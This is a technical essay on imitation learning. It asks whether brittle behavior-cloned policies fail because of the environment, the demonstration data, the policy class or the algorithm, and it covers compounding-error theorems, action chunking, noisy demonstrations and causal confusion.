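# Whether fragile policies learned from demonstrations are caused by the environment or by the learning algorithm

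## The question and what would count as an answer

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of an expert at work. The expert can be an older controller or a person steering a robot arm, and the learner gets no reward signal to measure its performance. Engineers use this method when demonstrating a task is easier or safer than writing a formula for success, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The simplest version, behavior cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. It is also the most common version, according to *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), and researchers still know relatively little about how robust the resulting policies are.

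Fragile policies learned from demonstrations often work well in the setting where the expert recorded the demonstrations and fail after a small change to it. *VLS* (2026), a paper on correcting robot policies while they run, lists clutter, a different supporting surface and a new object layout among the mild changes that cause sharp drops in performance. It attributes these drops to imitation learning itself, in which the policy picks up correlations between actions and the training context. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied Atari policies trained on reward rather than on demonstrations. In several cases, small image changes that hurt a policy in one game also hurt policies in other games, and Korkmaz argued that such overlap makes the weakness "an intrinsic property of the training environments". But the workshop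 abstract *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that plain reward-trained policies held up better than imitation-trained ones, which should not happen if the environment alone caused the weakness.

"Environment" means everything the learner does not choose: the dynamics, the observations, and which features happen to occur together. "Algorithm" means the training procedure: its loss, its optimizer, and whether the learner can act in the environment or ask the expert questions.

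### What each method learns from

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting in steps. At each step, the process is in a state *s*, the policy π picks an action *a*, the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state, and the function r(s, a) gives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over the horizon H, the number of steps for which the policy acts, and J(π) is the average return. In imitation learning, the learner has demonstration data, usually pairs of states (or camera images of them) and expert actions, but no access to r.

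Behavior cloning turns this into ordinary supervised learning. For continuous actions, a common loss is the squared error Σ‖aₜ − π(sₜ)‖², summed over the recorded steps. Cloning needs no knowledge of the dynamics, as Zare, Kebria and colleagues note in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023), and the policy need not act in the environment during training.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior, usually to train a policy on it by trial and error. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of driving across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at intersections the expert never crossed. IRL might instead recover a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which applies anywhere. However, many reward functions explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere explains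 all behavior, since it makes every policy equally good, so each IRL method needs a rule for choosing among the candidates.

Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other instead of explicitly searching for a reward. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator D learns to output high values for the expert's state-action pairs and low values for the learner's. The policy receives −log(1 − D(s, a)) as its reward, which is large when the discriminator classifies the learner's state-action pairs as the expert's. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes the aim as making the learner's distribution over states and actions match the expert's. Cloning, by contrast, matches only the expert's actions in states the expert visited.

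In interactive methods, of which DAgger is the standard example, the learner runs its current policy, the expert provides the right action for each state the policy reached, and training continues on the enlarged data set. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) sort imitation methods by whether they require running the policy in the environment and querying the expert.

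| Method | Acts in the environment during training | Needs an expert on call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior cloning | no | no |
| IRL followed by trial and error | yes | no |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | yes | no |
| DAgger | yes | yes |

A method's family name is only a rough guide to the middle column. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reviews seven adversarial methods, six of which train by interaction, and five IRL methods, four of which work from fixed data. Comparing "cloning" with "IRL" can therefore mean comparing losses, access to the environment, or both.

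### Three failures that share a name

Researchers call a policy brittle or non-robust for at least three reasons.

A policy can fail even when the environment hasn't changed. It makes a small mistake, lands in a state the expert never visited, has no data on how to recover, and makes a larger mistake. The policy itself causes this distribution shift. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) reports results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in the same environment that produced the demonstrations. Behavior cloning had an average return of 127, compared with 3506 for GAIL and 3570 for the expert.

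A policy can also fail because its environment changes in ways that nobody chose to do harm, such as a new background, a different camera angle or more friction. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a robot benchmark, covers 19 such changes, from object colors and reworded instructions to the objects' physical properties.

The remaining kind is failure under a small change to the observation, found by searching for one that does harm. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested five behavior cloning algorithms on simulated manipulation tasks where the best methods succeed nearly 100% of the time. They added one fixed pattern δ to every camera image, computed to maximize the cloning loss over the whole data set while changing no pixel's value by more than a small bound ε. Average success fell by at least 65%. Korkmaz makes the underlying idea precise by defining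 a sensitive direction as one along which a small shift of the observation sharply lowers expected return, while a random shift of the same size barely changes it.

Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of good results on the others, partly for logical reasons. A worst-case test measures the maximum harm over a small ball of images around the original. Most natural changes lie outside that ball, because moving a camera by ten degrees changes many pixels by a lot, so passing the worst-case test doesn't guarantee passing the natural one. The ball also contains many faint patterns that no camera would ever record, so a policy that survives every natural change could still fail the worst-case test. Both tests can also miss a policy that drifts off course by itself, if their episodes are too short for the drift to matter.

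A policy can have hardly any trouble with its own errors and still fail badly under an outside change. GAIL's score on Hopper, for example, fell from 3506 to 579 when Qi and colleagues added a nuisance variable to the observation. Robustness to one natural change also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. The robot policy in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) succeeds 97.4% of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks, 94.5% under camera changes and 91.7% under changes of wording, but it struggles when objects are in unfamiliar arrangements.

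Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran six policies from 400 matched starting configurations, first under each of six changes alone and then under all six together. In the worst-affected condition, 34.5% of the configurations came out differently than expected from the single-change tests. Some succeeded under every change alone but failed under the combination and, more surprisingly, others failed under one change alone but succeeded under all six. An average success rate can hide these differences completely because the two groups cancel out.

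### What high-dimensional observations add

The failures are most visible in policies that act on images, and a linear policy shows why. Its output is a weighted sum of *n* input numbers. Each recorded frame gives one equation for the weights, so with N frames and n greater than N, the weights that reproduce every recorded action (if any do) form a space of at least n − N dimensions. A color image of 84 by 84 pixels, the resolution in the experiments by Kalra and colleagues, holds 21,168 numbers. With 5,000 recorded frames, there are more than 16,000 independent ways to change the policy without changing its predictions on the demonstrations. Some of the resulting policies rely on pixels that show the object, and others on pixels that show the wallpaper. The environment determines whether the wallpaper predicts the expert's action, while the optimizer and the network determine which of the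 equally good fits training produces.

An input with more dimensions can also move in more directions. Suppose a policy is linear in its n inputs, every weight has size 1, and an attacker may shift each input by ε. Matching the sign of every shift to its weight moves the output by nε, while random signs typically move it by about √n·ε. The attacker's effect is therefore about √n times larger than that of random noise, or roughly 3 times for the 11 numbers that describe Hopper's state and 145 times for the image. Deep networks are not linear, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate, but it explains how a policy can tolerate random noise and still fail under a chosen pattern of the same size.

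An agent also cannot visit every state of an MDP with high-dimensional states, and Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts this among the root problems of generalization.

### Cause as what an intervention would change

Asking whether the environment or the algorithm causes the fragility requires a definition of "cause" that an experiment could test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys theories that provide one. They treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", so X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else, would change Y.

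Applied here, the effect is the robustness loss, the fall in performance from the training conditions E to a stated changed condition E′:

L = J(π; E) − J(π; E′)

The environment causes the fragility to the extent that changing only the training environment, and keeping E′ the same, removes L. The algorithm causes it to the extent that changing only the training procedure removes L. Both can be true at once. Korkmaz's survey divides the known remedies the same way, into techniques that modify only the training algorithm and techniques that modify the MDP in which it trains.

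Most robustness benchmarks do not perform this kind of intervention. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), for instance, changes one factor at a time in household tasks and compares each episode with an unchanged version. Because it changes the conditions in which a finished policy acts, it measures L but does not show what causes it. Finding the cause requires training again with one ingredient replaced.

One problem with the definition is that L can be small because a policy already performs badly in normal conditions. On Hopper, cloning scored 127 in normal conditions and 209 with the nuisance variable, so its robustness loss was negative, while GAIL lost 2927 points. That doesn't make the cloned policy more robust, since it had so few points to lose. Any claim about L should therefore be reported with the policy's score in normal conditions.

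Proposing to change the environment is incomplete without saying what to change it to. A critic of the algorithm can point out that a human expert who learned in the same kitchen as the policy copes with a new one. A critic of the environment can reply that the same algorithm would also have coped if it had learned in more varied kitchens. These claims are compatible, because each holds fixed what the other proposes to change. An answer therefore has to name the alternative environment or loss it is using for comparison.

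### Demonstration data and policy class

Asking whether the environment or the algorithm is the cause also leaves out the demonstration data and the policy class. The demonstration data are the recordings on which the policy trains. The same expert in the same environment can produce ten episodes or ten thousand, with or without examples of recovering from a mistake. The policy class is the set of policies that training can return, which the network architecture and the representation of actions determine.

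*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three situations by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and which states the expert visits. If the class contains the expert's policy and there is enough data, cloning recovers the expert. If the class is too narrow but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, a method with a simulator can correct the learner's drift without further help from the expert. If the class is too narrow and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches, the learner needs, in the worst case, an expert it can query during training. The dynamics and the cloning loss can be identical in all three situations.

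They also report that naive cloning gives excellent results on the standard simulated benchmarks when the policy class is unrestricted. Those benchmarks include the ones from the original GAIL paper, among them Hopper, the task on which Qi and colleagues saw cloning fail almost completely. Since the task and the loss are similar in both papers, the most obvious explanations for the different results are the amount of data and the network. Someone who had read only one of the papers could confidently conclude that the algorithm is at fault or that it isn't, depending on which paper they had read.

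Researchers often change the policy class and the loss together. Implicit behavior cloning, one of the five methods that Kalra and colleagues attacked, trains a network to score observation-action pairs and then searches for the best-scoring action. It differs from plain behavior cloning in both its loss and how it represents actions. It was somewhat more resistant to the attacks, but that result alone doesn't show which difference was responsible.

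The failure generally can't be divided into percentages among the four candidates, because it can be an interaction effect, one that appears only when several factors occur together. Suppose every cup in the training kitchen stands on a red mat, and a cloned policy learns to reach for red mats. Varying the mats would fix this. So would a method that can query the expert in a kitchen without mats, or a policy class that can respond only to the cup's outline. Each change alone removes the whole failure, so giving each full credit produces shares that add up to 300%. An experiment can still measure how much each change helps while the other factors stay fixed, but it needs careful design, because changing the environment usually means recording new demonstrations.

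### What depends on the answer

How best to spend money on the problem depends on the diagnosis. If the training environment is at fault, it has to be rebuilt, for example by randomizing textures, lighting and layouts, which benefits everyone who later trains there, whatever their method. If the data are at fault, the environment can stay as it is, but the expert has to record different demonstrations. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) takes the second approach. It looks for the visual changes that alter a trained policy's actions and uses them to decide which demonstrations to add. It also warns against the popular alternative of training a network to ignore irrelevant detail, because what is irrelevant depends on the task and can even change from moment to moment within it.

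If the method is at fault, the learner may need to act during training or to question the expert. But Zare and colleagues point out that trial and error can be dangerous on a road or in an aircraft, and that constant requests for labels tire human experts until their answers become late or wrong. A team would want good evidence of the cause before taking on these problems. It would want that evidence just as much before recording another thousand demonstrations for a network that cannot represent what the expert does, or changing how the simulator looks for a robot that fails because it never saw anyone recover from a slip.

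## How small errors grow once the policy acts

Compounding error means that a cloned policy's own small mistakes grow over the horizon, even in an unchanged environment. Several theorems describe this growth. They hold different things fixed (the dynamics, the data, the policy class or the learner's access to the environment), so they help separate the causes.

### A cart that the data never show off center

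Let the state x be a single number, the distance of a cart from the middle of its track, and let the action u be a push. (Control theorists write x and u for state and action.) At each step, the state becomes

x′ = 1.05x + u

so a cart that nobody pushes drifts 5% farther from the middle every step. The expert pushes back with u = −0.5x. This turns the rule into x′ = 0.55x, and any displacement soon dies out. Now suppose every demonstration starts exactly in the middle. Then x and u are 0 at every recorded step, and a learner that always outputs u = 0 has zero training error. It would also pass any test on demonstrations held back from training.

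A draft could displace the cart by 0.001, and so could the learner's own network if it output 0.001 once instead of 0. The expert reduces this displacement to less than a millionth within 12 steps, but under the learned policy it grows to 0.001 × 1.05ᵗ after t steps, which is 0.13 after 100 steps and about 17 after 200.

Changing the environment cures this. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 1.05, the same learner with the same data lets the displacement shrink to almost nothing in 100 steps. Changing the data also cures it. If someone nudges the cart during a demonstration, a single recorded step with x = 0.001 and u = −0.0005 rules out u = 0, and the only policy of the form u = −kx that still fits has k = 0.5. So does changing the algorithm to let the learner run the cart and question the expert about the states it reaches. Once a disturbance happens in one of those runs, the expert's answers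 reveal the right slope. (If no disturbance happens during training, the new data contain only x = 0 and the learner is no better off.)

A designer who knows the factor 1.05 can also fix the problem by restricting the policy class to u = −kx with k between 0.05 and 2.05. Every policy in this class fits the data perfectly and makes disturbances shrink.

### The square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on compounding error. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step t of the expert's episodes, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps.

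Start the learner and the expert in the same state, with the same luck. Until the learner's first mistake, they pass through identical states, so the probability that the first mistake falls at step t is at most εₜ. After that mistake there is no guarantee at all, and the learner may pay the full cost of 1 at each of the H − t + 1 remaining steps. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most

Σ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ εₜ = H²ε

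One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. Ordinary supervised learning has only the first factor, because mislabeling one photograph does not change the next one.

Errors can actually grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the predictor receives the correct previous output as input during training, but its own previous output afterwards. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the paper's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 for 100 separate predictions.

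In each round of DAgger, introduced in the same paper, the expert labels the states that the learner's policy reaches. In early rounds the expert can take some steps itself, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the data set with useless states. After the last round, the method returns the policy that did best on validation.

When the learner is trained on its own states, ε becomes its error rate in those states. Let μ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. We can bound the learner's extra cost by starting with an episode that the expert controls throughout and handing steps over to the learner one at a time, from the first step on. Each handover replaces one expert action with the learner's, which differs with probability ε on average and adds at most μ when it does. After H handovers the learner controls the whole episode,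 and its extra cost is at most μHε.

μ is small for the cart because the expert brings it back to the middle within a few steps. On a cliff road, nobody can undo a fall, so μ can be as large as H and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. These bounds are therefore evidence against cloning only where the environment allows recovery. They also depend on the policy class, because DAgger can't make ε small if no policy in the class fits the expert's answers.

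Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. The policy was a linear function of the colors in a 25 by 19 pixel image. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all much alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 frames per round, the policy never fell off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. Both methods used the same game and policy class, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training method fairly well, although DAgger changes the algorithm and the data together.

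### Cloning without the horizon penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do much better than the classical bound suggests. They studied the log loss, which adds up log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded steps and so penalizes a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did. Language models train on the same loss. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

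J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and R is the largest possible total reward of an episode. H doesn't appear. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether an episode has 50 steps or 50,000.

The older argument bounds the average error per step and multiplies it by H. Foster and colleagues instead measure error over whole episodes. If a policy would depart from the expert somewhere in one episode out of ten, then about one demonstration in ten exposes it, however long the episodes are. A departure is also equally likely in the learner's episodes and the expert's, because both pass through identical states until it happens. The shift from the states in the data to the states the learner will meet therefore adds no error.

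The result holds only if the policy class contains the expert's policy and the size of that class does not grow with the horizon, which usually means using the same network at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H, and the bound regains a factor of H. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H, which is still better than quadratic growth. If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with H².

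In experiments with normalized reward, performance relative to the expert stayed flat as episodes got longer on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and improved slightly on the Atari game BeamRider. A proof also shows that querying the expert can't help in general under these conditions. Even when recovering from a mistake loses at most 1 unit of reward, there are problems on which every method, including DAgger, has a loss of order H/n, where H is the horizon and n is the number of demonstrations.

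The guarantee holds in any MDP, so where its conditions are met, failures must come from too few demonstrations or too large a policy class, not from the environment or from cloning as such. But the argument counts any departure from the expert's exact action as a failure, which makes sense for button presses but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that this makes the guarantee empty when actions are continuous. For example, a learner given n noise-free samples of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds 1, can get within about 1/n of the function on average, but in the worst case it is exactly right with probability zero. The flat curve for Walker2d, which has continuous actions, shows that cloning can succeed in such systems, but the theorem doesn't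 explain why.

### Stable systems in which smooth policies fail

Simchowitz and colleagues ask what happens to the small errors that a continuous policy always makes. They start with systems that look harmless. A system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

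with the sum running over the steps k up to t. In words, the effect of any disturbance to the starting state or to an action fades exponentially. The cart with a factor of 0.9 meets this definition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The definition has to hold both for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control.

Even so, a policy can make a stable system unstable. On the cart with a factor of 0.9, the policy u = 0.2x fits the all-zero data as well as u = 0 does, but it makes a displacement grow by 10% per step instead of shrinking by 10%. A sensible learner could avoid this on the cart by outputting 0 when it has no evidence, but Theorem 1 of the paper gives a family of problems in which outputting 0 isn't a good option.

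The theorem covers "simple" policies. These respond only to the current state, their average action changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness they add is the same everywhere. A deterministic network with smooth activations qualifies, and so does one that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size. In every problem of the family, the system is exponentially stable with and without the expert, and there is an algorithm whose training error is at most of order εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as the number n of demonstrations grows. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem with

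execution error ≥ C₂ · min{1.05ᴴ · εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

where C₂ is a constant, L limits how fast the average action changes with the state and M limits its curvature. Until it reaches the cap, the error grows by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200. How the algorithm uses the data makes no difference. The bound applies to cloning with any loss, to reinforcement learning from recorded data and to IRL, as long as the IRL method does not go on to practice in the environment.

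The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. Each has two coordinates, p and q. With one of the parameter values that the construction allows, system A follows

p′ = 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁ and q′ = −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂

and system B follows

p′ = −0.9375p + 0.375q + u₁ and q′ = 0.5q + u₂

Without control inputs, both systems settle at zero, but System A does so only because p and q feed back into each other. In the demonstrations near the origin, p is always 0, and the expert keeps it there by choosing u₁ = −0.375q and u₂ = 0 in both systems. These demonstrations are therefore identical for the two systems.

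A learner that copies this cancels the term 0.375q, which removes the feedback that kept p under control in system A. The change in p then depends on the learner's own response to p, say an extra push of a·p. Each step multiplies p by 1.25 + a in system A and by −0.9375 + a in system B. These factors are 2.1875 apart, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever a is, p grows by at least 9% per step in one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would produce a large error on the demonstrations.

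The proof still needs something to push p away from zero, so half of the demonstrations start in a separate region where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only estimate. The estimation error, of order εₙ, becomes a displacement of p at the next step. The expert makes no such error, so the data never show how to correct it.

This works only because the learning algorithm has no information about which system it faces. With the equations, it could choose a = −1.25 for system A or a = 0.9375 for system B, and p would become zero in one step. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned policy keeps the system exponentially stable, the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error, which is a factor of 25 at any horizon for C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 0.5. More generally, then, an algorithm that had the dynamics could limit its search to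 policies that keep the system stable, though the search might be very slow. An expert always stabilizes the real system, but the same actions may not stabilize every other system that would have produced the same recordings.

Theorem 1 rules out the loss and the optimizer as causes, because its bound holds whichever loss and optimizer are used, even in an environment about as forgiving as control theory can define. The remaining causes are the policy class, the narrow demonstrations, and the algorithm's lack of access to the environment. The theorem is a worst-case result, though, so it proves that such systems exist but doesn't show how often robots encounter them.

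### Policies that escape the bound

If any one of the three restrictions on "simple" policies is dropped, the construction fails. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with x′ = ±ρx + u, where ρ is known and greater than 1 but the sign is unknown. A policy that alternates between u = ρx and u = −ρx brings the state to exactly zero within two steps, whichever sign is right. A policy with memory can work out the sign from its first step. A policy that chooses between the two actions at random, with equal probability, has an even chance of reaching zero at each step and then stays there, but an unlucky run goes far off course. Their Theorem 3 shows that errors still grow exponentially for smooth random policies of this kind, though up to a lower cap.

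They also trained policies on a four-coordinate version of the hard system, using 8,192 demonstrations, and tested each method from 80 starting states. Plain cloning with a squared loss drifted along the direction that should have stayed at zero. The drift got worse as training went on, even while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. They improved further with action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without using the states in between. With chunking, errors did not grow exponentially. Random actions produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, because the system is stable and the effects of random actions fade. The effect of chunking is easier to isolate than the effect of diffusion,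 because the diffusion policies also differed from the plain cloned ones in network, batch size and learning rate.

Another option is to round continuous actions to a grid, which makes exact agreement with the expert possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that with log loss, the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if disturbances to the expert's runs die out and the rounded policy gives nearly the same action probabilities in nearby states. It also shows that limiting the slope of a deterministic policy isn't enough to rule out exponential growth. In continuous control, then, this guarantee for log loss depends on both the environment and the kind of policy the expert follows.

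### Unstable dynamics and spread-out data

Theorem 4 of Simchowitz and colleagues drops the requirement that the system be stable by itself. The expert still stabilizes it, as a person does when balancing a broom. For every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, there is then a problem on which the execution error is at least C₂ · min{2ᴴ · εₙ, 1}. The factor 2ᴴ is already about a million at a horizon of 20 steps. Memory, randomness and jagged policies no longer help. The proof requires the state to have at least roughly 43 dimensions for a horizon of 100 steps and 61 for a horizon of 1,000. In lower dimensions, alternating pushes can still work.

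Here the environment is much more responsible for the failure, because its instability rules out the remedies that remained under Theorem 1. It isn't the only cause, since the failure still depends on demonstrations that never show a recovery and on an algorithm that can neither try actions in the environment nor query the expert. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises engineers to diagnose imitation failures by looking at data coverage, chunk length, training choices and distribution shift, rather than blaming supervised learning itself. Theorem 4 limits that advice, because no chunk length or training choice is guaranteed to work when the dynamics are unstable and the data is narrow.

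Theorem 5 does give a guarantee for better data. The system may again be unstable by itself, but the states in the demonstrations have to be "well-spread", meaning that their probability density varies gradually over some region and few of them lie near its edge. If the expert stabilizes the system and both policies are smooth, plain cloning has an execution error of at most a constant times H times its training error, plus a small term for the states near the edge. The constant depends on the dimension, the smoothness and the stability of the system under the expert, but nothing grows exponentially. This is because a smooth policy with a small average error on spread-out states must also be nearly right in a small neighborhood around them, so a learner that strays a little is still somewhere it has learned to act. For the cart, this means recording some demonstrations that start off center.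 The theorem keeps the dynamics and the cloning method and changes only the data, so it is the most direct evidence in this group that the demonstrations can be the cause.

### Why executing chunks helps

A follow-up paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), proves theorems about two common practices in robotics. The theorem on chunking applies to systems that are stable by themselves. If the chunks are long enough, the error over a whole episode is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the episode is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe stability and smoothness, so short chunks can be enough.

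The cart with a factor of 0.9 shows why. The bad policy u = 0.2x multiplies a displacement by 1.1 at every step, or by 2.6 over ten steps. Suppose the policy instead plans ten pushes ahead, using a wrong model in which the factor is 0.5. In that model, the displacement shrinks to 0.7 of its size each step, so the planned pushes are 0.2x, 0.14x, 0.098x and so on. When the real cart executes them without feedback, its displacement after ten steps is 0.67 of its original size. The model and the policy are both wrong, but the planned pushes die out, and the cart's own stability has time to shrink the displacement before the policy reacts again. With chunks of five, the displacement would still have grown slightly.

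Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations from a trained expert network. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting many actions but executing only one before predicting again helped little, so the benefit didn't come mainly from learning better features. Chunking benefits here from the robot's low-level controller, which holds the arm at whatever position the policy commands and so makes the system the policy controls stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that lacks this kind of stability, naive chunking performed very badly. Chunking changes the policy class, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the environment.

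Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, doubt that stability fully explains why action chunking helps. They trained diffusion policies on images from Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted a demonstrator's action best, whereas the current observation should have done so if people reacted only to what they currently see. They then used the same networks as delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. These policies did as well as chunking or better, without reducing the number of decisions in an episode.

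In other settings delay alone was not enough, and Lazzati and colleagues found a further benefit of chunking. A network trained on chunks learns to predict an action from observations of many ages, so it behaves like an ensemble of policies. Choosing the delay at random at each step reproduced the performance of chunking in simulation and on real robots. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error. But when chunking helps a policy trained on human recordings, it may partly be compensating for the demonstrator's reaction time, which is a property of the data. Reaction time can't explain the tool-hanging result, because the expert there was a network that responded to the full current state.

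### Noise in the demonstrations

The other practice that Zhang and colleagues analyzed works even when the system is unstable on its own. While the expert demonstrates, the person collecting the data adds random noise to each action before the robot executes it, but records the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small disturbances. If about half of the demonstrations are noisy and half clean, the squared error over an episode is at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on the demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound assumes smooth dynamics and policies, an expert who stabilizes the system, and noise that isn't too large. It doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which applies only to demonstrations from an undisturbed expert.

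Unlike Theorem 5, this result doesn't require data spread in every direction. A learner's mistakes and the noise both enter the system through the actions, so noise pushes the demonstrations farthest in the directions where the dynamics amplify mistakes most. The learner therefore gets the most examples in those directions. Errors grow slowly in directions that the noise barely reaches. The clean half of the demonstrations matters because noise can shift the average path away from the expert's usual one. With noisy demonstrations alone, an error of order σ⁴ can remain.

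On HalfCheetah, noise of size 1 changed each action component by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that level, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended actions improved the policy. With enough noise, a single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger, which has to query the expert again each time the policy is retrained. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, DAgger sometimes did worse than the single round because it collected its data by running poor policies. Once there were enough noisy demonstrations, the share of clean ones hardly mattered.

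The dynamics of these runners did not change, and the learner still trained by ordinary cloning, so the improvement came from the data. That weakens the argument that cloned policies are fragile because cloning lacks interaction, at least where someone can safely disturb the expert. Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may not suit highly dexterous robots, and they leave open how much repeatedly querying the expert adds once the demonstrations contain recoveries.

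## Features that predict the expert's action without causing it

Besides making small mistakes that compound, a cloned policy can rely from the start on a spurious feature, which predicts the expert's action in the demonstration data without causing it. Such a policy can match new demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail as soon as the feature no longer predicts the right action.

### The brake light

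De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave this failure its usual name, causal confusion. In their example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road. The extra information made the first network worse because it learned to brake when the light is on.

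The wrong rule can fit the data better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the camera records ten frames per second, the driver brakes for 3 seconds out of every 30, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A rule that brakes exactly when the light is on disagrees with the driver in only 2 of every 300 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. It is 99.3% accurate, but a car following it that sets off with the light off will never brake. A rule that brakes for pedestrians but misreads 2% of the images is far safer, but it is only 98% accurate, so it scores worse on held-out demonstrations.

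In the recordings, the light carries information about the road because the driver controlling it could see the road. Once the policy is driving, its own previous action controls the light, so the light no longer carries that information.

### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created this situation in five tasks: Hopper, the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, and MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. In one version of each task, the observation included the previous action, as extra numbers in MountainCar and Hopper and as a symbol drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In the other version, random noise replaced the extra numbers, and the game images had no added symbol. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both versions.

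All the policies reached a validation error near zero. The returns of policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower validation loss but also a lower score than the one that did not.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint Wang and colleagues' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a driving policy the car's recent path improved its fit to held-out demonstrations (a perplexity of 0.834 instead of 0.989, where lower is better) but roughly doubled its collisions, from 3.38 to 6.49. The recent path reveals past actions, but it is an input an engineer might reasonably include, not one planted to mislead the policy.

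Their remedy has two stages. During training, a single network receives each observation with a random subset of its variables set to zero, along with a list of those variables, so it learns a policy for every possible subset. Hopper's 14 numbers (11 for the state and 3 for the previous action) allow 16,384 subsets. The algorithm then runs some of these policies in the environment, records their returns, and uses linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, it had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action, and its returns came close to those of policies trained without the previous action. Another version queries the expert about states where the policies choose different actions. That worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

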